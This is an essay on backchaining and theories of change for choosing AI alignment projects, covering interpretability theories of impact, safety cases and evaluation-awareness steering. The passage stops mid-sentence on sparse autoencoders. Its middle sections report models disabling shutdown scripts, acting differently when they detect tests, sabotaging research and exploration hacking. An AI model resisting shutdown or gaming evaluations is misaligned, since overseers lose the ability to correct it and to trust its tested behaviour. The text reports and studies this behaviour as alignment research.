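# Backchaining and theories of change in choosing alignment research

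## What is backchaining, and how did it come into alignment research?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of it concerns transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Backchaining is one way for researchers who want such systems to be safe to decide what to work on now. They start from the outcome they want, ask what would have to come before it, and repeat the question for each answer until they reach something they can do today.

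Suppose a team wants its colleagues to back a project. It will have to give a presentation, which needs a slide deck, which needs figures on how the project is doing, so the team should start by collecting the figures. This example comes from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about alignment. By February 2018, people there were calling this technique of working backward from a goal "backchaining".

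The same chain, read in the other direction from the figures to the colleagues' support, is a theory of change, or theory of impact. It states the causes by which a piece of work is supposed to bring about its goal. Backchaining is one way to produce a theory of change. The opposite procedure, forward-chaining, starts from what can be studied or done now and follows whatever gives useful feedback. Alignment researchers have debated the two procedures especially vigorously for interpretability research, which tries to understand how a trained AI model works, often by examining its internal computations. The researcher Neel Nanda drew up a longlist of theories of impact for interpretability.

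### Expert systems and social programmes

The vocabulary of chaining comes from older work in AI. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that reasons from rules supplied by human specialists) that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe explain its control strategy in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984) with two rules: if A then B, and if B then C. A forward-chaining program starts with the fact A, derives B, and then derives C. MYCIN mostly chained backward. To establish C, it found the rule that concludes C, which requires B, and then the rule that concludes B, which requires A. If it had no information about A, it asked the physician, so the questions were relevant to the case and could usually be answered in a word. Both methods reach equally valid conclusions,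 but they differ in which facts the program looks for.

Planning programs applied the same idea to actions. They built a tree of possible action sequences backward from the goal until one branch reached the present situation.

This efficiency also appeals to researchers, who can study only a few of the many possible topics. But MYCIN started with a set of written rules, while a researcher working backward from safe AI has to come up with their own ("if we could do B, then C would follow") and may be wrong about any of them.

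The phrase "theory of change" arose separately, in the evaluation of social programmes. *TOC Origins*, a short history from the website theoryofchange.org, traces the underlying ideas to the late 1950s and credits the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss with popularising the term in 1995. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss was writing about large anti-poverty initiatives whose sponsors doubted that standard evaluation suited them. She uses a simpler example, a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people, and breaks the theory behind it into fifteen "micro-steps": young people hear of the training, sign up, attend, learn the skills, look for work, find that jobs exist in the trades they trained for, and so on until they are regular workers with good earnings. Many of these steps are unreliable, which is how Weiss explains why such programmes achieve so little, in the best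 cases an employment rate perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher than among people who did not take part. An evaluator who tracks every step can at least find out which one failed.

Weiss's steps run forward, from the programme's activities to its result. Working backward became prominent as practitioners adopted the tool for planning. Anderson (2004) wrote a report on this use, *Theory of Change as a Tool for Strategic Planning*, for the Aspen Institute, the American policy organisation that had also published Weiss's chapter. In *Theory of Change Technical Papers*, Taplin, Clark and colleagues (2013) make working backward the core of the method. A group sets its long-term goal, maps the preconditions back to the present, and only then picks its activities. They contrast this with "so-that" reasoning, in which a grantee decides to raise media coverage of uninsured children so that the public becomes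 aware, so that policymakers take an interest, so that policies change, so that more children have insurance. Each link might well hold, but the grantee chose media coverage before asking what insuring children requires.

Taplin and colleagues have the group ask, at every level, what must be in place for an outcome and whether those preconditions are sufficient. For example, a slide deck may be necessary for a presentation, but a team with an excellent deck can still fail to persuade anybody.

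### Theory of change against "theory of action"

Aaron Swartz, the programmer and political activist, took the phrase "theory of change" from the nonprofit world and wrote about it for a general audience. In *A Theory of Change* (September 2008), he complained that most campaigning groups have a couple of steps at the beginning (write to your congressman, send a letter to the paper) and a couple at the end (stop emitting carbon, prevent global warming), with nothing to connect them.

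A second essay, *Theory of Change*, followed in March 2010 and drew the contrast that alignment researchers later picked up. What Swartz calls a "theory of action" works forward from what a person already knows how to do. If they want a smaller defence budget, a blogger writes a blog post and an academic publishes some papers. A theory of change works backward from the goal. For the budget to shrink, Congress has to pass a smaller one, which takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature. The politicians need a motive to support it, which might be conviction, re-election or pressure from their peers. A stranger who tries to convince a leading member of Congress in a hallway will get a smile and a nod, so the campaigner has to find the people whom politicians trust and persuade them first. Swartz stops there, still some way short of an action, and concedes that the exercise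 is too long to be worth doing for a single blog post.

Swartz's example also involves a choice. Of the possible motives, he follows conviction because it is the most standard, and leaves aside organising voters in the politicians' districts. Working backward turned up both routes but gave no reason to prefer either. In the comments, a reader named Seth Finkelstein raised a different difficulty, which is that one can work all the way back and find that one cannot do the thing, or that nobody knows how. He had in mind Swartz's other example, a plan for writing a bestseller, but the possibility is also serious in alignment.

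The LessWrong post *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action* used Swartz's contrast to criticize how some people who want to improve the world choose a life path: they consider only the paths they have already thought of and ask which looks most like helping. A commenter objected to equating theories of change with backward planning, because the early papers explaining the thinking behind WikiLeaks contain no plan of many steps, only a belief that one particular mechanism is a lever. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to use separate names for the procedure (backward planning) and the product (a theory of change).

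### Backward induction is something else

People often treat backchaining as another word for backward induction, a method from game theory. An earlier version of the theory-of-change page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, listed "backward induction, backwards mapping or backchaining" as names for a single method. People in the 2018 LessWrong discussion also assumed at first that backchaining and backward induction were the same, until a commenter corrected them.

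Backward induction starts from all the possible end states of a game and works out the best move at every position. For example, in a game with ten stones, two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one or two stones left, the player to move wins. With three left, that player loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. The player to move wins again with four or five left and loses with six. Labeling every position up to ten in this way shows that the first player should take one stone and leave nine. The result is a complete solution, which includes a reply to every move the opponent could make.

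Backchaining starts from one desired outcome and looks for a path to it. It doesn't assign values to other outcomes or guarantee that the path it finds is the best. Game theorists can solve the stone game because they know all its positions and rules. Nobody has such a list for the future of AI, so only backchaining, the weaker method, is available. The name is also used for a separate technique for working out how ordinary training could produce a supposed failure of an AI system. Adam Shimi (2020) credits this technique to the researcher Evan Hubinger in *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment*.

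### Why alignment invites the method

Evaluators of a job-training programme can measure how many participants find and keep jobs. Weiss cites a programme in San Diego where, after two years, about 6 percent more of the participants than of a control group had jobs. A follow-up at five years found that some of the difference had faded. Alignment researchers cannot test their work this way, because the outcome that matters is how the arrival of transformative AI turns out, which happens once and has no control group. The most worrying systems are also more capable than those available to study now, so results on today's models may not carry over. Researchers get some feedback from successful experiments and citations, but a project can do well on both and make no difference to whether AI is safe.

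Before surveying possible solutions, *AGI Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, says that nobody really knows what a solution should look like. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Researchers therefore can't measure their progress toward a solution and have to rely on a theory of change instead. The theory at least explains why a result obtained this year should matter later, in enough detail for other people to criticize the reasoning.

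Even quite a low standard can exclude some work. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a LessWrong post by an alignment researcher, calls it a very bad sign if someone can't imagine even one concrete story in which their plan works. Its author starts from the goal of lowering the odds that humanity wipes itself out with superintelligent AI and backchains to two ways of doing so: raising the chance that someone builds such a system safely, or lowering the chance that someone builds it unsafely. Some kinds of interpretability pass because they help with the first, and governance work passes because it helps with the second. The author rejects work that is unlikely to help with either.

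### A story of success as the test: Orthogonal

The research organisation Orthogonal applied the method more strictly. It works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Tamsin Leake, its co-founder and head of research, set out its plan under the pen name carado in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023). Leake's rule is to devise an "at least remotely plausible" story of how the world escapes disaster from AI, and then to study only what fits into that story.

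In this story, researchers write down a goal entirely in mathematics, such that pursuing it would lead to good worlds (Orthogonal's candidate is a construction called QACI). They also design an AI that takes such a goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. The goal has to be mathematical because an AI's concepts change as it learns. If its goal refers to a concept inside the system, such as "human welfare", the goal may no longer refer to what the researchers intended once that concept changes. From this Leake concludes that questions like what GPT-4 wants are confused and that a backchaining researcher would never have taken them up. He also concludes that most current attempts to understand the insides of existing AI systems are the wrong approach, and harmful on balance when published.

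Leake does not claim that the plan will probably work, and writes that it may not save even a tenth of possible futures. One commenter on *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* liked backchaining as a general strategy but wanted to see more of how the approach applies to easier problems. The request is fair, because people following a plan that produces results only at the last step have little chance to discover that an early step is wrong.

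Orthogonal's test is also only as good as the story it starts from. That story rules out most work on the insides of current models, while the "unreasonably specific" post, which backchains from much the same hope, includes some of that work. Backchaining required both to state their assumptions, but it could not establish whose assumptions were true.

### Breaking the story of disaster: Xu

Mark Xu's *Defusing AGI Danger* compares backchaining with another way of finding research questions, using the example of a bomb that is about to explode. The goal is to keep anyone from getting hurt. Someone who backchains reasons that defusing the bomb would achieve this, that defusing it requires knowing about bombs, and that a class on bomb disposal would teach them what they need. But there is no time to take a class. Xu argues that people who backchain can fixate on one path to a goal when there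 are many.

Xu then asks why the explosion would hurt anyone. The timer reaches zero and activates a diode, current flows from the battery into the explosive, the bomb flings out bits of metal at high speed, and the metal hits people standing nearby with nothing in the way. If this account is complete, preventing any one step is enough to prevent the harm. One could stop the timer, keep the diode from activating, cut the circuit, move the people away, put up a barrier, or give them armour. By contrast, a plan for success usually needs every step to hold. Xu adds that people find it easier to be specific about something they expect to happen than about something they only hope for.

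To apply this to AI, Xu takes an argument from the researcher Richard Ngo that makes four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own, the goals will by default differ from what people want, and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future. Xu looks for the weakest claims. Economic incentives support the first and last, so Xu focuses on the two about goals. An AI would come to have goals because training rewards systems that do their tasks well, and having goals helps with many tasks. This suggests asking which useful tasks goals do not help with, and predicting data may be one. Small errors in an AI's goals would matter because, on this argument, any imperfection leads to misalignment. This suggests asking how to make alignment survive imperfect goals, a question Xu matches with existing work on corrigibility,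 the property of an AI that accepts correction and shutdown. Xu derives six questions in all and finds some current line of research for each.

The value of breaking a story of disaster depends on whether the story is true and complete. Xu compares the situation to checking a thousand-line program, where finding no bug in the first ten lines makes you only slightly more confident in the program. If AI is dangerous by default and can go wrong in many separate ways, breaking one story achieves about as little, and Xu says that backchaining from the desired outcome is then more useful. Breaking particular stories is worth much more if the first things people try have a fair chance of working. A story can also be persuasive but false. Someone who fears a ghost in the machine that rewrites its own code may spend years on safeguards against self-modification without making anyone safer.

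In the replies, a reader who leaned toward expecting disaster by default proposed that researchers split their effort according to their odds. Xu disagreed at first. If 80 percent of a series of random digits are ones and the rest are zeros, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right 80 percent of the time; guessing "one" on only 80 percent of the turns is right 68 percent of the time. The reader answered that research has diminishing returns. Suppose an approach has a chance p of being right, and each doubling of the hours spent on it adds the same amount of value. If a share x of the hours goes to it and the rest to the alternative, the expected value varies as p·log(x) + (1 − p)·log(1 − x), which is greatest when x equals p. On that assumption, a researcher who is 80 percent confident in an approach should give it 80 percent of the effort. Xu partly agreed, saying that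 a researcher should spend all of today's time on the approach that now looks best, but should expect that estimate to change, so that over the long run this approach gets about 80 percent of the hours.

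## How is a chain from the goal to a research project built and tested?

A researcher who backchains writes down the end state, chooses a critical path (one of the few routes that could lead there), and works back along that path, step by step, to something they could start now. They then check whether each step is realistic. Finally, they compare that first action with other things they might do.

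*Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* works through an example in which someone considers joining an AI company's evaluations team to test models for biological risks. Evaluations give people information about a system without making it safer, so they lower the odds of catastrophe only if they keep someone from building an unsafe system. For that to happen, someone has to act on the results, such as a company holding back a model or a government regulating it. A company is more likely to listen to its own evaluators than to outsiders, so the evaluator should work inside one. The company also has to take biological risk seriously enough to stop because of it, and the test has to be relevant to that risk. The chain ends with the person joining the team and building the test.

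The story is called "unreasonably" specific because such a detailed chain is unlikely to come true as written, but the detail makes its assumptions visible. The author thinks the biggest assumption here is that the company will be willing to slow down or add safeguards. Someone who expects companies to ignore their evaluators has much less reason to take the job, however good the tests are. A researcher who accepts the assumption can re-examine it occasionally and otherwise ask only whether each new test is relevant to the danger. The author also warns against searching for a plausible story until one turns up. Sometimes the work does not lead to the goal, and the researcher should then consider changing the work.

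A sound chain shows that an action helps, but something else might help more. Suppose that avoiding superintelligent AI takes international coordination, which needs support from politicians, who listen to the public. People are more likely to support an idea they have heard about, so talking to friends and family about the risk is useful. One author who accepts this argument still asks whether contacting a political representative or reaching more people online would do better. In a comment, the author suggests a rough rule for comparing such options, which is that each layer of distance from the decision-maker divides your impact by five to ten. A policy writer whom a president's advisers read is two layers out, and so has between a twenty-fifth and a hundredth of the president's influence. Someone further out can make up for some of this by reaching thousands of people.

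*11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists the questions that Dane Sherburn, a young researcher, uses to choose between projects. The list starts with a believable story of how the project reduces the risk from AI or, better, an estimate in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe. One reader doubted that a solo project ever reaches one microdoom and proposed counting in nanodooms, each equivalent to saving about eight of the people now alive. Most of the other questions cover things a chain leaves out, such as whether the first feedback will come within a day or after months, and how easy it would be to drop the project. Using existing models instead of training new ones can make experiments 10 to 100 times faster, which may matter more than a small difference between two chains.

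### From the chain to an experiment

A chain that ends in "find out how to detect deception" is still too vague to determine which experiment to run. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains a change of direction by the company's interpretability team, describes how the team gets from such a goal to an experiment in a "focused project". (The team also runs exploratory projects, guided by curiosity.) A focused project starts from a theory of change for how the work could help AGI go well. The team picks a problem on the critical path of that theory as its North Star, an intermediate goal that would bring the world closer to being prepared for AGI. The North Star usually concerns future systems, so the team translates it into a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models where success is evidence of progress toward the North Star.

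Suppose the theory of change is to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers. One possible North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy task, some researchers can train a model to have a particular goal, and others who don't know the goal can try to find it. Another possible North Star is to detect deception, and the proxy might be to catch models lying in ordinary use, for example about having faked software test results. Google DeepMind has doubts about this proxy because somebody would first have to find natural examples and show that they really are deception, and it may be more sensible to wait for clearer ones.

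To test a proxy, the team asks whether success on it would change their minds about how close they are to the North Star. If not, they need a different proxy. Even a good proxy can become misleading if researchers optimise for it too hard, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions such as "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team therefore looks for ways that success on the proxy could fail to mean progress toward the North Star, tries its methods on different data, and replaces the proxy if it no longer measures that progress. The theory of change usually stays the same throughout a project.

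The team then tries the simplest methods first. In one project, it investigated whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would shut down before finishing them, but it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning rather than examining its internal computations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they investigated no further. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

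### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Google DeepMind team's main example of a proxy task comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. But the model's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested, so it might behave worse outside the tests. The team's theory of change is that people need to be able to evaluate how aligned future models are. Its North Star is to stop models from acting differently in tests, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a model that already shows it.

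Anthropic's researchers did this by changing the model's activations, the numbers that represent what it is processing. They compared the activations for two contrasting statements, one about an AI being tested and one about an AI talking with a user. The difference, called a steering vector, roughly represents "this is a test". The researchers then pushed the activations the opposite way while the model worked through 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do wrong, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that every vector they tried reduced the model's remarks about tests. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to as much as 8–9%, although most left it at 5% or below and several at zero. Ten random vectors of the same size produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence that the increase did not come merely from disturbing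 the model.

Google DeepMind's conclusion that the original tests "were measuring evaluation awareness" and not alignment is stronger than the results support. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any of the vectors. In a separate evaluation about sabotaging research, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In another about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic took this to mean that recognising tests accounts for only part of the improvement. It also could not rule out that the vectors represented some idea of ethics as well as testing, in which case suppressing them would itself have made the model behave worse.

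Researchers can address this doubt by studying a habit unrelated to ethics. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) to its Python programs during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model behave during evaluations as if it were deployed. The researchers already knew how the model behaved in deployment, so they could check the result.

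Another mistake would be to measure success by how rarely a model mentions tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models and found that the activations of all six at least partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversation. But how test-like a prompt looked in the activations barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. These correlations may understate the relationship, because at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of test awareness. Still, a team that counted only the mentions could eliminate them while the model's activations continued to distinguish tests from ordinary conversation.

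Later work also supports trying simple methods first. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments on a model that outputs a special marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker and worked better than steering vectors. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. Evaluation awareness has meanwhile become a bigger problem. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions evaluations significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

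### Safety cases as backward planning

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe where its developer plans to use it. Researchers can also write one for a system that does not exist yet, then work on the missing evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) does this for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate, in which one AI argues for an answer, another challenges the argument, and people, or a simulation of their judgement, decide who is right. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy.

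The claim at the top is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes. Buhl and colleagues split it into four:

1. Training has brought the AI close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An AI that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate stays below a limit, ε, because training continues.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

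The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes before the company resets its data centre. If the agent takes n actions in that time with an error rate of ε, the expected number of bad actions is ε × n. With invented figures of 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.001, that is ten. This is reassuring only if Z, the number of bad actions needed for effective sabotage, is well above ten and the agent cannot continue a plan after a reset.

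Buhl and colleagues split each claim again until they reach evidence, or a place where evidence should be. To support the first claim, for example, the company has to show that the AI did not engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding strategies that training would have rewarded. Nobody yet knows how to show this reliably, and Buhl and colleagues call it a major gap. They also leave the evidence box blank for the assumption that small errors in the debate's probabilities will not change its outcome. These gaps become research problems. Researchers can try to design debates that do not need the assumption, or train models to exploration-hack so that they can test countermeasures. The sketch became the basis for the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.

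This is backchaining with stricter rules. If the sub-claims don't logically imply the claim above them, a "side-claim" must explain why they are enough. Taplin and colleagues similarly have planners ask whether a set of preconditions is sufficient. The stricter version also includes "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. For example, an AI could make a bad argument look valid by using the same word in different senses in different parts of a debate.

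*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from safety-critical industries without adopting enough of the practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers tend to use one after development to justify deployment. The objection applies less to a sketch that researchers write years ahead to decide what to study. But the sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers only a narrow setting in which a few mistakes do little harm, and they say its argument is not strong with current techniques.

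### Multiplying the steps

Every step in a conjunctive chain has to hold, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used this reasoning in a 2022 reply to Neel Nanda's longlist of theories of impact for interpretability. Nanda was more excited about using interpretability tools to audit a finished model, while Shah was more excited about using them during training.

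Shah objected that auditing lacks a good story of success. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. If the audit finds that the model is deadly, its developer holds it back, but someone else builds a similar system and causes the disaster instead. The audit can still help by persuading people to wait, but only if they were uncertain about the danger, the auditing tools produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the extra time prevents the disaster. To help in training, the tools only need to remove deception that would otherwise arise.

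The following figures are invented. Let deception arise with probability 0.3 in both cases.

| Use of interpretability | Calculation | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a finished model | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.029 |
| During training | 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.045 |
| During training, if the pressure breaks the tools | 0.3 × 0.05 | 0.015 |

The last row reflects Nanda's worry. Training changes a model in whatever way improves its score, so if the score depends on an interpretability tool, the model may learn to deceive in ways the tool misses. A model examined only after training has had no such feedback on how it represents its thoughts. The opposing argument is that the tool would catch a crude deceiver, and if sophisticated deceivers develop only out of crude ones, training would never produce them.

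The 0.3 appears in every row, so it doesn't affect the order. Training ranks higher if its one remaining step has a probability above 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.096. The dispute is therefore about how well the tools still work after training, which counting steps does not settle. Shah also said that the probabilities matter as well as the number of steps, and that developers could use the tools both ways.

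In March 2023 Shah returned to the comment and wrote that it undersold auditing. If rival developers know that a company audits its models deeply, they may worry less about what it will release and feel less need to race it. This is a second route to impact, and it does not depend on the first. Suppose that rivals trust the audits with probability 0.2 and that their restraint then prevents a disaster with probability 0.1, which gives 0.02. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.029) × (1 − 0.02), or about 0.048, slightly more than the 0.045 for training. (Rivals might find tools in training reassuring too, which would raise that figure as well.)

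*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that when we add up the probabilities of many routes, slight overestimates of each can produce a large overestimate of the total. Ten separate routes at 0.02 each seem to give 0.2, but if the true probability of each is 0.005, the total is 0.05.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The better-known error is to make the outcome look too unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, named this the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, guesses a probability for each, and multiplies them into a tiny number. His example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, for a total of about 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four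 of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while the chance on prediction markets was about 74 percent.

Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such results. People forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by adding stages. But the most important mistake is failing to condition each estimate on the stages before it. The correct formula for three steps is

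P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

To estimate the last term, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which A and B have already happened, and that world may be very different from the one they expect. Silver would have had to ask how strong a candidate Trump must be if he had already survived four stages.

The final 0.4 in the audit chain was the chance that extra time makes the difference. A researcher should estimate it for a world where the evidence has already convinced most people of the danger. Developers in that world might well cooperate and use the time, so perhaps the figure should be 0.7. That would raise the product from 0.029 to 0.050, putting auditing ahead of training even without the second route.

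Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. In his post, Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. A commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, calls it a "purported" fallacy. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if they are properly conditional, and Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way seems too strong.

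The number of steps also depends on how finely someone divides the chain. Shah's single step for training, that the tools get rid of deception, could be split into three: the developer uses the tools, the tools detect the deception, and training removes it rather than hiding it. If each has a probability of 0.5, their product is 0.125, somewhat below the 0.15 in the table. Two chains are comparable only if they are divided equally finely.

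## What happened when interpretability research was judged by its theories of impact?

Shah's argument about auditing addressed only a few of the theories on Nanda's list. In 2022 Nanda was doing interpretability research at Anthropic and kept hearing different accounts of how such work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, so he collected them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. He spent one to three hours listing about twenty theories, without trying to avoid overlap.

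In several of the theories, interpretability helps other research. Researchers who can see why a model gives misaligned answers can improve their alignment methods faster. They might also learn how models change as they grow, or find a real case of a failure that so far exists only in theory. Other theories cover the two uses that Nanda and Shah disagreed about, auditing a finished model and using the tools during training. A developer could also look only for deception, which should take less understanding than a full audit.

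Some theories depend on how people and institutions respond. Rival developers who can inspect each other's systems may trust each other more, and regulators could require audits. In another theory, called "microscope AI", people train a system to do a complex task, study how it does it, and then do the task themselves without ever deploying the system. People could also train trustworthy AIs to interpret more powerful ones.

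Nanda had a small discussion group rate the theories out of ten. Helping other alignment research came first, followed by auditing for deception and then auditing in general, which was the most controversial of the highly rated theories. Trust between rival developers came last, just below regulation. Nanda warned against taking these quick ratings seriously, and the low rating for trust soon looked doubtful because Shah's later case for auditing relied on much the same effect.

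One entry is that interpretability may not need a theory of impact, since it is hard to imagine a world where understanding these systems doesn't help. The group ranked this entry fifteenth out of nineteen.

### Segerie's critique

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, described a world in which understanding AI systems is worth little because simpler methods do the same job, and could do harm by helping people build dangerous systems sooner. Segerie set out to criticize Nanda's list of theories of impact but ended up criticizing most of the case for interpretability.

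Segerie repeatedly asked whether interpretability was the most direct way to reach a given goal, and usually answered no. He argued that people who audit models for bad behaviour talk to them and see what they do, and that interpretability had not helped anyone find the prompts that get around GPT's safeguards. He thought someone who wants AI companies to cooperate should work on governance. To catch deception, he preferred to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. If DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a GPT-like model, he expected ordinary prompting to have played the main part.

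He also questioned Nanda's use of induction heads as an example of how interpretability could help people predict future systems. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. They form quickly during training, at the same time as the model's ability to copy jumps. But researchers can detect that jump without looking inside the model, by having it copy a random sequence. Interpretability explained a change they could already measure, so the example doesn't show that it could have predicted one.

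Another complaint was that interpretability tries to serve too many aims at once, when each would be easier to pursue separately. This is a little unfair to Nanda, who was collecting arguments and did not propose that one project should satisfy them all. The complaint is fairer to the field as a whole, because researchers who can cite twenty possible benefits can always cite another when one fails to appear.

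Segerie could not find a clear description of what finished interpretability would look like. One possibility was "enumerative safety", listing all of a model's features (roughly, the concepts it represents) and checking for dangerous ones. But a feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognize a gun, and an ability such as hacking can arise from parts that are harmless individually. Another was to reverse-engineer the whole model. Researchers had explained why GPT-2 small, a very small language model, completes certain sentences with "Mary" instead of "John", but their explanation covered a single word of output and did not cover why the model was considering those two names.

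His evidence that interpretability speeds up AI progress was weaker. He said work on induction heads had led to better model designs. He also pointed out that engineers had made models run faster with a method very similar to the logit lens, an interpretability technique for reading a model's intermediate guesses at the next word. But he noted that they had not cited the logit lens, so they may have come up with the method on their own.

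Segerie thought too many newcomers were choosing interpretability, though he did not want everyone to stop working on it. He noted that at one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on the subject. Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the critique but agreed that junior researchers were probably overweighting interpretability.

### The replies

Ngo and Shah objected to judging this kind of research by working backward from a goal at all. Others accepted the exercise but disputed its results. Abram Demski was considering doing more interpretability work and read the critique to see whether it would change his mind, which it mostly didn't. He thought much of it amounted to saying that existing work is unimpressive, which researchers can address by doing better work. His own plan resembled "retargeting the search", which means finding the part of an AI that represents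 its goal and changing it to represent a better one. Segerie had called this idea promising and barely criticized it.

Demski's reply is convincing as an answer to the claim that interpretability cannot help, but less convincing as career advice. A poor record is some evidence that the work is hard, and Segerie was mainly asking what the next researcher should work on.

Ryan Greenblatt gave the critique more support. He thought mechanistic interpretability, which builds an account of the whole model from small components such as neurons, would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. For almost any randomly chosen part of a model, researchers would have to explain 90 percent of the "bits of optimization" that training put into it. Roughly, they would have to understand enough to build an AI as good as the original would have been with 90 percent of its training compute. For a model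 with a trillion parameters, Greenblatt expected the explanation to take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

By this standard the field had hardly begun. Work on curve detectors, which are neurons in image models that respond to curved lines, had explained about half of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Greenblatt estimated that this was well under 10 percent of the bits, because most of the effort in training goes into the last small improvements. But he thought research that starts from the model's overall behaviour could be useful with a much less complete understanding. Nanda's theories also differ in how much understanding they require, since certifying that a model is safe would take something close to Greenblatt's standard, while giving an auditor a useful clue would not.

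*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers three general objections that its author draws from Segerie's critique. The first is that an AI could in principle hide deception in its weights so well that no tool would find it. The author agrees, but replies that trained networks are a special class of programs, and that engineers have formally verified versions of the Linux kernel even though no method can verify every possible program. Another objection is that understanding every neuron would take too much effort. The author replies that this may be unnecessary, just as engineers can check whether a bridge is stable without modelling its crystal structure. Deception is a large-scale behaviour, and if only a few such behaviours are active for each word a model produces, checking them all could take little effort.

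The author has the most sympathy for the third objection, that powerful AI will probably arrive before the tools are ready. The author offers the replies only as plausible stories and considers none of them more than 50 percent likely. They are enough to show that some interpretability research is worth doing, but not that it deserves more people than governance or ordinary testing, the comparison that worried Segerie.

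In a later comment on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda said he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He still wavered on whether to think about theories of impact day to day or just do good science. Either way, he preferred to keep several theories in mind rather than work back carefully from "a specific and fragile theory of change".

### What DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

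Nanda went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind, and in December 2025 the team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models almost completely, for two main reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly, such as recognizing tests and exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability, including its own work. Its clearest example of disappointing progress was the sparse autoencoder.

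Researchers built sparse autoencoders to deal with superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron takes part in representing several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activations, x, as a sum of a few items from a long dictionary:

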